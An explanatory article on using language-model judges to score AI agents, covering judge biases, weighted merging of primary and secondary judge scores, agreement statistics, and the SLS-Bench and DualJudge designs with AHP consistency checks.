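# Scoring AI agents with two judges: how primary and secondary evaluations are merged, and where they disagree

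## How language models judge agents, and why a second judge is added

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, calling software tools or editing files, then reading the results and choosing the next step. For some tasks, a program can check the result, for example by running a test suite on code or querying a database to see whether a booking exists. Many tasks have no such check, and nobody has time to read thousands of long runs, so developers often have another language model read them. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, or to pass or fail, the output of another AI system.

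The method became popular in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time when choosing between two answers. A year later, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing the single judge with a panel of smaller, more varied models. Both papers dealt with written answers, but agents are harder to judge because much of what they do happens outside the text.

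### What a judge reads and returns

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic case as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing being evaluated, C is whatever the evaluator supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict. For an agent, x may be just the final answer or the trajectory (the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results). C normally includes the task and a rubric (a written list of what to look for), and sometimes a reference answer known to be right. The verdict can be a number, a label such as pass or fail, or a preference between two answers, often with a written critique.

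*MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a personal computer, runs its judge once for every rubric item. Each time, the judge receives the task instruction, that single item, the agent's complete action history and every screenshot in order, up to 100 of them. It then returns success or failure. The score for a task is the weighted share of items passed.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested judges on a much easier task, outside agent evaluation. The judges received an exam question, a model's answer and the verified correct answer, and had to return true or false. Ten recent models averaged 96.5% accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the study treated the judges' own majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, but a reference answer clearly makes judging easier.

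Agent judges often have no such reference and can use only what x and C contain. You et al. note that workspace files, database records and live web pages can lie outside the supplied text, so a trajectory may read well even though the task failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) says judges typically err by giving an agent credit for saying it succeeded, which results in a false acceptance, a pass for a run that failed. The paper treats this as worse than a false rejection, a fail for a run that succeeded, because it puts a broken agent into use, while a false rejection leads only to a retry or a discarded sample. A second judge given the same record has no more access to the outside evidence than the first.

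### Where single judges go wrong

Other faults lie in the judge itself. The main ones are these:

- Order sensitivity: the verdict changes when the same two answers swap places.
- Preference for length or polish: longer or better formatted answers score higher than their content warrants.
- Own-family preference: answers from the judge's own model, or a related one, score higher than other judges would put them.
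- Strictness or leniency: the judge's errors fall mostly on one side.
- Run-to-run inconsistency: the same judge scores the same output differently on a second reading.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of answers affects verdicts by showing twelve judges 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, each pair in both orders. On average, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. Small models lowered the average (Qwen2.5-7B kept 31.1% of its verdicts), but even GPT-5 kept only 83.2%. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. It tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The judges' verdicts changed with the order in 31.4% of comparisons, and the most stable judge's changed in 24.4%. Reversals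 are more likely when responses are this similar, so these rates are probably near the high end of what an evaluator would see.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured order bias differently, using pairs of identical answers and recording the net lean towards the first slot. Across five judges, the bias was at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. This seems to contradict the previous two results, but a net lean near zero is compatible with many reversals in both directions. For example, Mikhailov and colleagues found almost no net lean in DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, yet 22% of them changed with the order.

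Evaluators usually score an agent's run without a rival answer beside it, but this does not eliminate order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the entries in a rubric also changes scores. Even with the least biased judge in the study, switching from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases.

The evidence on length is more mixed. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. On overall quality, this gap disappeared when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight 2026 models rank answers to physicians' questions. A doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places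 better out of eight. Neither result isolates the effect of length, because longer answers may also contain more information. Physicians have also not finished their own review of the medical answers.

In a controlled test, Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their length, so that an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Preference for the longer version ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, where a negative score means the judge favored the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, under a single prompt. In a study of customer-service agents, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge did not score longer replies higher. Length preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an evaluator has to measure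 it in each case.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's data. When the content was the same, four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown formatting to plain prose. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four picked the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

A judge's accuracy does not show whether it is too strict or too lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked at 124 items on which nearly all their judge set-ups agreed, and sorted the remaining errors by direction. Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were all false acceptances, while GPT-5.5's were all false rejections. The balance also varied with the prompt. Over the whole test, false acceptances made up 81.3% of errors under a minimal prompt and 52.4% under a long, detailed one.

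Language models that judge agents mostly err towards leniency. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, found three false acceptances for every false rejection, and about two to one for the strongest judges. All the model families in that test tended to accept unfinished tasks, so the errors of two judges picked at random are unlikely to cancel out. A judge's leniency also varies between benchmarks. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

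Variation between repeated runs is a smaller problem, at least at the settings evaluators normally use. Norman and colleagues had 16 judges score the same items three to five times with sampling randomness set to zero. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect repetition, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder benchmark. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B at 0.992, also had the worst order bias of the 16, so it was consistently repeating the same mistake.

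That last case explains why evaluators add a different judge instead of running the same one again. Repeated runs average out a judge's random variation but not its consistent errors, while a different model may err in the opposite direction. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three judges built on different models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% for the toxicity of sentences and by 37% for their sentiment. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google now recommends running at least two different models on the same output. Adding a judge helps less when the judges make the same mistakes.

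### Merging two scores

The primary judge is the evaluator that the designers chose first or trust most, and its score stands if there is no other. A secondary judge corrects, confirms or overrules it. A merge rule turns their scores into one result, and the simplest such rule is a weighted average:

S = w × S1 + (1 − w) × S2

S1 is the primary judge's score, S2 is the secondary judge's, and w is the primary judge's weight, its share of the final score. The two weights sum to 1. Suppose that both judges score from 0 to 1, that the primary gives a run 0.8 and the secondary gives it 0.5, and that the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Then

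S = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71

Rearranged, the formula is S = S1 − (1 − w) × (S1 − S2). The secondary judge moves the primary score towards its own by a fixed fraction of the gap between them. Here the fraction and the gap are both 0.3, so the score moves by 0.09. The merged score therefore lies between the two inputs, and if both judges are too generous, it is too high as well. The weight has little effect when the judges' scores are close. With a gap of 0.3, raising w by 0.1 changes the merged score by only 0.03.

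An offset is a judge's consistent tendency to score higher or lower than another judge or than the truth. Each judge's offset affects the merged score in proportion to that judge's weight. With weights of 0.7 for the primary judge and 0.3 for the secondary, if the primary scores 0.10 too high and the secondary 0.05 too low, the merged score is 0.7 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.055 too high. The offsets cancel completely only if they have opposite signs and the weights happen to balance them.

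The average also hides disagreement. A merged score of 0.71 could come from judge scores of 0.8 and 0.5, or from two scores of 0.71. Other merge rules take the gap into account. For the run scored 0.8 and 0.5, taking the lower score gives 0.5. A rule that requires both judges to pass the run, with a pass mark of 0.6, would fail it, although its average would have passed. An evaluator might also refer every run on which the judges differ by more than 0.2 to a person, in which case this run gets no automatic score.

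Each of these has a drawback. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20% of failed runs and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both judges to pass a run cuts false acceptances to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) but raises false rejections to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Real judges' errors overlap, so the reduction in false acceptances would be smaller. Referring runs to a person avoids this tradeoff only when the judges disagree and someone is available to review the run. The reviewer never sees runs that both judges wrongly pass.

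### Two kinds of validity gate

A merge rule often comes with a validity gate. People use this term for two different checks, one that must pass before a score counts and one that must pass before a run can earn any credit.

An output gate tests whether the judge has produced a usable verdict. Judge outputs sometimes break the requested format, stop early, or omit the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues found that 76.9% of outputs followed their format strictly. A more forgiving parser recovered a valid verdict in 90.5% of cases, but in only 62.7% for the small model Phi-4-mini. They counted each missing verdict as an error, which makes sense when the judge is being tested but not when the agent is. In the running example, an evaluator who enters an unreadable secondary score as zero gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which penalizes the agent for the judge's formatting. Setting the unreadable score aside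 leaves the primary judge's 0.8.

A credit gate tests the run and can set its score to zero. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses such a gate, though it scores written answers rather than agents. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points available, unless it contains a safety-critical error, in which case the score is zero. If an agent booked the right flight but charged a card without permission, a similar gate would change its merged score from 0.71 to 0, regardless of the weights.

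*MyPCBench* reports a milder version alongside its ordinary score. Its "perfect rate" counts only tasks in which every rubric item passed, so a run that satisfies 90% of the weighted rubric has an ordinary score of 0.9 but adds nothing to the perfect rate. Failing a credit gate is a finding about the agent, whereas failing an output gate is a fault in the evaluation and leaves the agent's quality unknown.

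### Measuring agreement

Evaluators who use two judges need to know how closely the judges agree with each other and with a reference outcome. A reference outcome is the result used to check a judge, such as tests passed, the final state of a database, or an expert's label. Five measures of agreement recur in this literature, and a small invented example shows how they can give different results. Three judges score five runs, and the pass mark is 0.6. Run 2 uses the two scores from the merging example.

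| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Run 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Run 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Run 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Run 5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Percentage agreement with A (pass/fail) | | 60% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa with A (pass/fail) | | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation with A | | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Spearman correlation with A | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute difference from A | | 0.30 | 0.04 |

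Percentage agreement is the share of runs on which two judges reach the same verdict. If judge A passes only the first three of five runs and judge B passes only the first, they agree on the first, fourth and fifth runs, which is 60% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects the share of runs on which two judges agree for chance. It is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Suppose judge A passes 60% of runs, judge B passes 20%, and they agree on 60%. By chance they would both pass 12% and both fail 32%, so p_e is 0.44 and kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.56, or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when nearly all runs succeed. If 90 runs in 100 are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with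 the true outcomes 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the headline figure, and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, because with chance agreement at one third, the level they give for MT-Bench, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, since their percentage excludes every item that people had called a tie. Their advice is still sound, but percentages and kappas are comparable only when both cover the same items.

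Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their rank order. Judge B always scores exactly 0.3 below judge A. Both correlations are 1.00 because they ignore the overall level of the scores, but the two judges reach opposite verdicts on two of the five runs. Judge C swaps the order of the top two runs and has lower correlations with A, but its scores are much closer to A's and its verdicts are identical. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several measures because a judge that is stricter or more lenient than human graders by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even when its scores are far from theirs.

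Mean absolute difference measures how far apart two judges' scores are, which correlation does not. It ignores the direction of each gap, so a signed average is also needed to show which judge is stricter. The signed average cannot replace it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment test, judges were off by an average of 0.07 points on a seven-point scale when errors could cancel, and by 0.37 points per item when they could not.

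How much an offset matters depends on what the scores are for. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that its judges scored 0.21 points below human annotators on average. It did not correct the offset, because one panel scores every model and a constant shift does not alter a ranking. The same shift can change whether a run reaches a pass mark, as runs 2 and 3 in the table show.

In the same example, merging A and B at weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.81, 0.71, 0.61, 0.41 and 0.21. Every score is 0.09 lower than A's, but the ranking and all five verdicts are unchanged, so the second judge adds nothing. A secondary judge can change a ranking only if the gap between its scores and the primary's varies.

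A model judge can agree closely with people when scoring agent trajectories. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which scores the values that agents display in their runs, the judge and the human raters gave the same mark on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Where they differed, the judge had most often given full marks for something that people thought was half done. Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that their scores are right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges with human ratings and found a Pearson correlation of 0.53 between the judges, but only 0.28 and 0.34 between each judge and the people. Both judges scored too high, so the average of their scores would also have been too high.

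## Equal weights for a strict judge and a lenient one: SLS-Bench

SLS-Bench, a benchmark for agents that analyze computer logs, gives equal weight to a judge found to be too strict and a more lenient one. The pairing is meant to make their errors offset each other.

### The task and the rubric

*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) contains 90 tasks built from public incident reports, which engineers write after a system fails. In each task, an agent gets a log file, averaging 56,000 entries, and a Python interpreter to search it. The agent must write a summary that describes the system, traces the failure phase by phase and names the cause. The logs are synthetic. GPT-5.2 turned each incident report into a detailed model of the failure, and from that model wrote a reference summary of about 2,400 words and a program that generates the logs.

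The judge compares the agent's summary with the reference and never sees the logs, so a mistake in the reference would mislead any judge. The rubric has seven dimensions:

- Structure: the summary has the required headings and format.
- System reconstruction: it identifies the same system, components and interactions.
- Timeline structure: it has the same phases, in the same order and at the same times.
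- Timeline progression: it describes the same changes from one phase to the next.
- Diagnosis: it gives the same chain of causes.
- Support alignment: its evidence supports the same conclusions.
- Uncertainty: it hedges where the reference hedges.

The judge marks each dimension on a four-step scale, then combines the marks into one overall label. Diagnosis and timeline progression matter most.

| Label | Score | Meaning |
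|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 1.00 | Could replace the reference |
| Good match | 0.75 | Same story, with only minor faults |
| Partial match | 0.50 | Broadly right about the cause, but with a material fault |
| Weak match | 0.25 | Fragments of the right story, with major faults |
| Mismatch | 0.00 | A different story |

Much depends on whether a fault is minor or material, and a strict judge and a lenient one can easily differ on that.

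### Choosing the judges

Iakovlev and colleagues made a calibration set, a collection of outputs whose correct scores are known, to compare candidate judges. They prepared five summaries for each of ten tasks, one per label. The strong match was a paraphrase of the reference. They damaged this paraphrase by increasing amounts to get the good, partial and weak matches, and used the reference from an unrelated incident as the mismatch.

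GPT-5.2 gave the intended label on 45 of the 50 summaries (90%) and became the primary judge. But on the agents' own summaries, it sometimes took off marks for harmless additions, such as exact log values missing from the reference. The rubric explicitly allows such details if they are consistent with the reference. The designers refined the prompt, but GPT-5.2 kept penalizing these additions.

SLS-Bench then added Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a secondary judge. Changing the model often helps more than changing the prompt. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-answer test, switching models changed the share of errors that were false acceptances by up to 56.1 percentage points, about twice the effect of a more detailed prompt. Sonnet was more tolerant of harmless additions, but it also missed more real faults and gave the intended label to only 31 summaries in the calibration set (62%).

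The calibration set poorly tested the problem Sonnet was meant to fix. Its summaries were paraphrases, damaged paraphrases and mismatches, with no category for good summaries with extra detail. GPT-5.2 could therefore score 90% even though it penalizes additions, and Sonnet's leniency toward them did little or nothing to raise its score.

The designers also wanted to reduce model-family bias. GPT-5.2 had written the references, and the agents under test included several GPT-5.4 models. Averaging halves any preference GPT-5.2 has for its own family, but adds half of any preference Sonnet has for Claude agents. Agents from other developers would gain from neither preference. Both judges still compare every summary with a GPT-5.2 reference.

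### When opposite offsets cancel

With equal weights, the error in the merged score is half the sum of the two judges' errors. Suppose a summary deserves 0.75:

| Strict judge | Lenient judge | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

An individual score is right only if the two judges' errors on that summary are equal and opposite. An agent's average over many summaries can be right even when the individual scores are wrong. If half its summaries follow the second row and half the third, every score is wrong by 0.125 but the average is exactly 0.75. That is good enough for comparing agents, but not for deciding which summaries an engineer can rely on.

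The judges' biases also cannot cancel at the ends of the scale. If a summary deserves 1.0 and the strict judge gives it 0.75, the lenient judge cannot go above 1.0 to compensate, so the average is at most 0.875.

*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), which predates LLM judges, uses "bracketing" to describe two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. If two judges bracket the truth at least once across a set of estimates, averaging their estimates gives a lower mean absolute error than picking one of the judges at random would on average. The average can still be less accurate than the better judge.

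A rough calculation from the calibration results shows why that distinction matters here. Assume that every wrong label was one step off, an error of 0.25. GPT-5.2's five errors in 50 give a mean absolute error of 0.025, and Sonnet's 19 errors give 0.095. Picking a judge at random would give 0.06. Averaging does best if Sonnet erred in the opposite direction on all five summaries that GPT-5.2 got wrong. Those five would come out right, but the other 14 would each be off by 0.125, for a mean error of 0.035. In the worst case, the mean error is 0.06. On this calibration set, averaging would therefore do worse than GPT-5.2 alone even if the errors cancelled as often as possible.

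GPT-5.2 probably makes more errors on the agents' summaries, because they contain harmless additions. Suppose that its errors are always one step too low and that Sonnet scores 38% of summaries one step too high. If the two judges' errors coincide as often as possible, the average is more accurate than GPT-5.2 alone only when GPT-5.2 is wrong on more than about 13% of summaries. If the errors never coincide, that threshold rises to 38%. Iakovlev and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's strictness as slight and occasional, so it is not clear that averaging made the individual scores more accurate.

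### Checks on the merged score

SLS-Bench reports that the two judges' mean scores differed by no more than 0.12 for any of the 14 models tested. This suggests that the judges are consistent, but it is little evidence that their errors cancel, because the gap between the judges depends on the difference between their errors, while the error in the merged score depends on the sum. Suppose the strict judge's mean is 0.12 below the lenient judge's. If the truth lies halfway between them, the average is right. If the lenient judge is right, the average is 0.06 too low. If both judges are too low, by 0.30 and 0.18, the average is 0.24 too low.

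Another check tested whether the judges respond to meaning rather than wording. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded all 90 references while keeping their meaning, and the two judges gave these versions an average of 0.99. The designers also produced versions that kept most of the original words but changed the meaning, and these averaged 0.17 (0.14 from GPT-5.2 and 0.20 from Sonnet). This is good evidence that neither judge is just matching words. But nearly all of these summaries should score close to 0 or 1, so the check barely tests the middle of the scale, where the judges disagree about additions and minor faults.

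The human comparison comes closest to testing the merged score against an outside standard. One evaluator scored 25 summaries, from five models on the same five tasks, without knowing which model wrote each one. Unlike the judges, the evaluator checked the summaries against the logs.

| Model | Human evaluator | Average of two judges | Judges minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 0.95 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
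| Opus 4.6 (low) | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (medium) | 0.35 | 0.38 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The evaluator and the judges rank the models identically, although the designers chose models spread across the whole range of scores, which makes agreement easier. The evaluator's scores average 0.45 and the judges' merged scores average 0.33, with the largest gap for the best model. Taken at face value, this means the merged score was too strict even with the lenient judge included. However, the evaluator used a shorter and more forgiving rubric, which could explain some or all of the gap. The comparison therefore supports the ranking but does not establish that the two judges' offsets cancel.

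### Offsets in other pairs of judges

Results from outside agent evaluation suggest that the errors of a strict judge and a lenient one may not cancel out when their scores are averaged. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to act as strict or lenient judges of Korean essays and news summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over six models, the strict judge scored essays 0.75 below the human scores and summaries 0.61 below. The lenient judge scored essays only 0.09 above the human scores, and summaries 0.06 below. The midpoint of the two was therefore about 0.33 too low on both tasks. An ordinary single judge was 0.14 too low on essays and 0.35 too low on summaries, where its prompt also asked for strictness.

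SLS-Bench relies on one model being stricter than the other instead of assigning them roles, but a model's strictness can also change with the task. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judges with human scores on 977 Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000. Eleven of them scored too low on average. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, was 30 points too high, and the harshest, Sonnet 4.6, was 189 points too low, so averaging even these two would leave a score about 80 points too low. SLS-Bench uses Sonnet 4.6 as its lenient judge.

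A balance between two judges may not hold after a model update either. Sunkavalli found that Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Offsets can also vary with the quality of the work. In two of four sets of English essays, judges became harsher relative to human raters as the essays got better, and in another set they became more lenient. In SLS-Bench, two judges could therefore balance each other on mediocre summaries but not on excellent ones.

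Measuring a judge's offset and subtracting it is more direct than looking for another judge with the opposite offset. When Sunkavalli did this using 100 human-scored essays, the typical error across the judges fell from 191 points to 160. For one harsh judge and a pass mark of 600, wrongful fails fell from 56% of all essays to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction made that judge much less biased, but about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

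### Half the weight for the less accurate judge

Equal weights seem reasonable because GPT-5.2 had a known fault that a better prompt did not remove, and Sonnet was less prone to it. They also avoid tuning the score to an unrepresentative sample. Weights fitted to a set of 50 artificial summaries with few or no harmless additions would probably have given Sonnet too little weight.

The main objection is that Sonnet is also lenient about real faults. Suppose one summary deserves 0.75 but includes harmless extra detail, so GPT-5.2 gives it 0.50 and Sonnet gives it 0.75. Another deserves 0.50 because of a material fault. GPT-5.2 gives it 0.50, but Sonnet misses the fault and gives it 0.75. Both summaries average 0.625, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Changing the weights would not separate them, because both received the same pair of scores. An evaluator would have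 to look at why GPT-5.2 took off marks.

Sonnet's errors also seem to be concentrated on weak and good matches, where they matter most because the benchmark uses the good match label to define a reliable summary. Iakovlev and colleagues report that both judges reliably recognized mismatches, partial matches and strong matches, and that GPT-5.2 was better at telling weak matches from good ones. Sonnet mislabeled 19 of the 50 calibration summaries, and only 20 of the 50 were weak or good matches. If it was reliable on the other three labels, it must have mislabeled most of those 20.

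Adding more judges does not necessarily prevent missed faults. In *Beyond Consensus* (a different paper from the one by Song and colleagues), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2%. The models were older and the task was different, but the results illustrate the risk of combining judges that miss the same faults. SLS-Bench is less exposed to this risk because its primary judge is strict, but when GPT-5.2 catches a fault that Sonnet misses, averaging their scores halves the penalty.

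### Rankings and the 0.75 threshold

The two judges rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. SLS-Bench's rankings also correlate with those of o11y-bench (0.81), which tests agents on system monitoring, and OpenRCA (0.90), which tests whether they can locate the cause of a failure. The OpenRCA comparison covers only five models. These correlations and the human comparison make the broad ranking fairly credible.

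None of this evidence validates the scores themselves, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, all 12 judges had Pearson correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human scores, although their average scores differed by as much as 219 points.

This matters because Iakovlev and colleagues use an average of 0.75, the score for a good match, as the threshold for reliable incident reconstruction. The best agents, GPT-5.4 at medium and high reasoning effort, score 0.73, close enough for the choice of weights to decide whether they reach the threshold. If the two judges differed by the full 0.12 on one of these agents, their scores would be 0.67 and 0.79, and giving the lenient judge two-thirds of the weight would raise the average to 0.75. On the five tasks in the human comparison, the judges scored GPT-5.4 (high) well below the threshold,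 while the evaluator scored it well above.

The choice of second judge can matter more than the weights. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges gave pass/fail verdicts on the same assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Averaging GPT-5.4's pass rate with Claude's gives about 59%, while averaging it with Gemini's gives about 48%. The benchmark itself uses a majority vote, but the same calculation applies to any design that adds a second judge. Deciding which average is more accurate requires a reference, such as expert labels for a sample of the assertions.

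An average of 0.75 also does not mean that the typical summary is reliable. An agent could reach it with a good match every time, or with a strong match on three-quarters of the tasks and a mismatch on the rest. An engineer who has to act on a single summary would need to know what share of summaries reach 0.75, and calculating that share requires accurate individual scores.

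## A weight that depends on the judge's own consistency: DualJudge

DualJudge, a 2026 method for judging written answers, varies the weights of its two scores, whereas SLS-Bench gives each judge half the weight on every summary. DualJudge also gets both scores from the same model, which evaluates an answer once as a whole and once criterion by criterion. The more consistently the model compares the importance of the criteria, the more the criterion-based score counts.

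### Two scores from one model

The direct score is a single overall number from 1 to 10 or 1 to 5. The structured score comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for decisions with several competing criteria. The model compares the criteria two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other. These comparisons are used to calculate a weight for each criterion, and the structured score is the weighted sum of the answer's scores on the criteria.

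*AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (2024) had already used AHP with an LLM judge. It had a model look at pairs of sample answers and explain why one was better, then used the top reasons as criteria for comparing the rest. DualJudge adds the direct score and a rule for combining the two. In DualJudge's experiments, all questions in a category share one set of criteria.

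A model can usefully serve as its own second judge because its verdict depends on how an evaluator asks for it. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-70B both scored answers and chose between them, its scores contradicted its choices 23.32% of the time. A second method can therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a physics answer is wrong and the model can't detect the error, both scores will probably be too high.

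### From comparisons to weights

Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, describes a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), with fractions for the reverse direction. Suppose a model judges answers on correctness, completeness and clarity. It rates correctness as 2 times as important as completeness, completeness as 3 times as important as clarity, and correctness as 6 times as important as clarity. The comparison matrix is then:

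| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Completeness | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clarity | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

These comparisons agree perfectly, because 2 × 3 = 6. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce every entry in the matrix. If an answer earns 0.9 for correctness, 0.7 for completeness and 0.5 for clarity, its structured score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.80.

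Now suppose the model rates correctness as only 3 times as important as clarity, and leaves its other two comparisons alone. No set of weights fits all three. AHP finds a compromise in the matrix's main eigenvector, the list of positive weights w that satisfies

A w = λmax w

Here A is the matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the matrix by these weights scales them all by the same factor. In the example, the weights become about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14, and the structured score falls slightly, to 0.78.

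The eigenvalue also measures how badly the comparisons conflict. For n criteria, λmax equals n if the comparisons agree perfectly and exceeds n otherwise. With three criteria, Saaty gives a formula that needs no matrix software:

λmax = 1 + d + 1/d, where d = (a × c / b)^(1/3)

The letters stand for the comparisons of the first criterion with the second (a), the second with the third (c), and the first with the third (b). In the inconsistent example, d is the cube root of 2 × 3 / 3, or 1.26, and λmax is 3.054. The consistency index is

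CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1) = 0.054 / 2 = 0.027

This number is hard to interpret alone, so AHP divides it by the random index, the average CI of matrices filled with random comparisons, to get the consistency ratio (CR). A CR of 0 means that the comparisons are fully consistent, and a CR of 1 means that they conflict as much as random ones do on average. The random index for three criteria is 0.52, so the CR here is about 0.05.

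DualJudge also has a fuzzy variant of AHP, which replaces the single number for each comparison with a range. Instead of "3 times as important", it might use a value between 2 and 4, with 3 the most plausible. The range depends on the model's reported confidence, so low-confidence comparisons have less influence on the weights. This helps only if comparisons with higher reported confidence are also more reliable.

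### The 0.15 threshold

DualJudge accepts a matrix if its CR is 0.15 or lower. If the CR is higher, DualJudge automatically adjusts the comparisons to reduce the conflict and can also have the model regenerate them. This check is an output gate because it tests the judge's work, not the answer's quality.

Saaty recommends stricter limits of 0.05 for three criteria, 0.09 for four and about 0.10 for more. In *A Statistical Criterion of Consistency in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Alonso and Lamata (2005) argue that the usual limit of 0.10 is too strict, especially for large matrices, and that the limit should depend on the number of items compared. They generated 100,000 random matrices of each size and recorded the spread of λmax.

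By their figures, a judge that compared three criteria at random would pass a limit of 0.15 between 25% and 30% of the time. The pass rate would fall to between 5% and 10% with four criteria and to below 1% with five, so the gate is a serious test only when there are more than three criteria.

Sensible comparisons can also exceed the limit. Suppose a judge considers correctness 5 times as important as completeness, and completeness 6 times as important as clarity. Perfect consistency would require a value of 30 for correctness over clarity, but the scale stops at 9. Alonso and Lamata argue that a reasonable evaluator should accept a matrix with these values. They give its CR as 0.14, but the random index in their own table yields 0.16, which is over DualJudge's limit. A judge with strong but orderly views can therefore look less consistent than one with mild views.

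Automatic repair raises a different problem, because it can reverse a judgment. In Saaty's example, a family choosing a house compares eight criteria, and their comparisons have a CR of 0.17. The most inconsistent comparison rates the neighborhood 6 times as important as the house's general condition. The value that best fits their other comparisons makes general condition about twice as important as the neighborhood. Saaty's procedure suggests this change to the family, who can accept it, move part of the way or refuse. If they refuse every suggested change, they postpone the decision until they understand the criteria better.

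Saaty (2001), in *Decision-Making with the AHP*, warns that forcing comparisons to be consistent can distort the weights, and says any changes should be voluntary and plausible. An automatic repair lacks this safeguard and lowers the CR whether or not the new comparison is closer to what the judge should have said.

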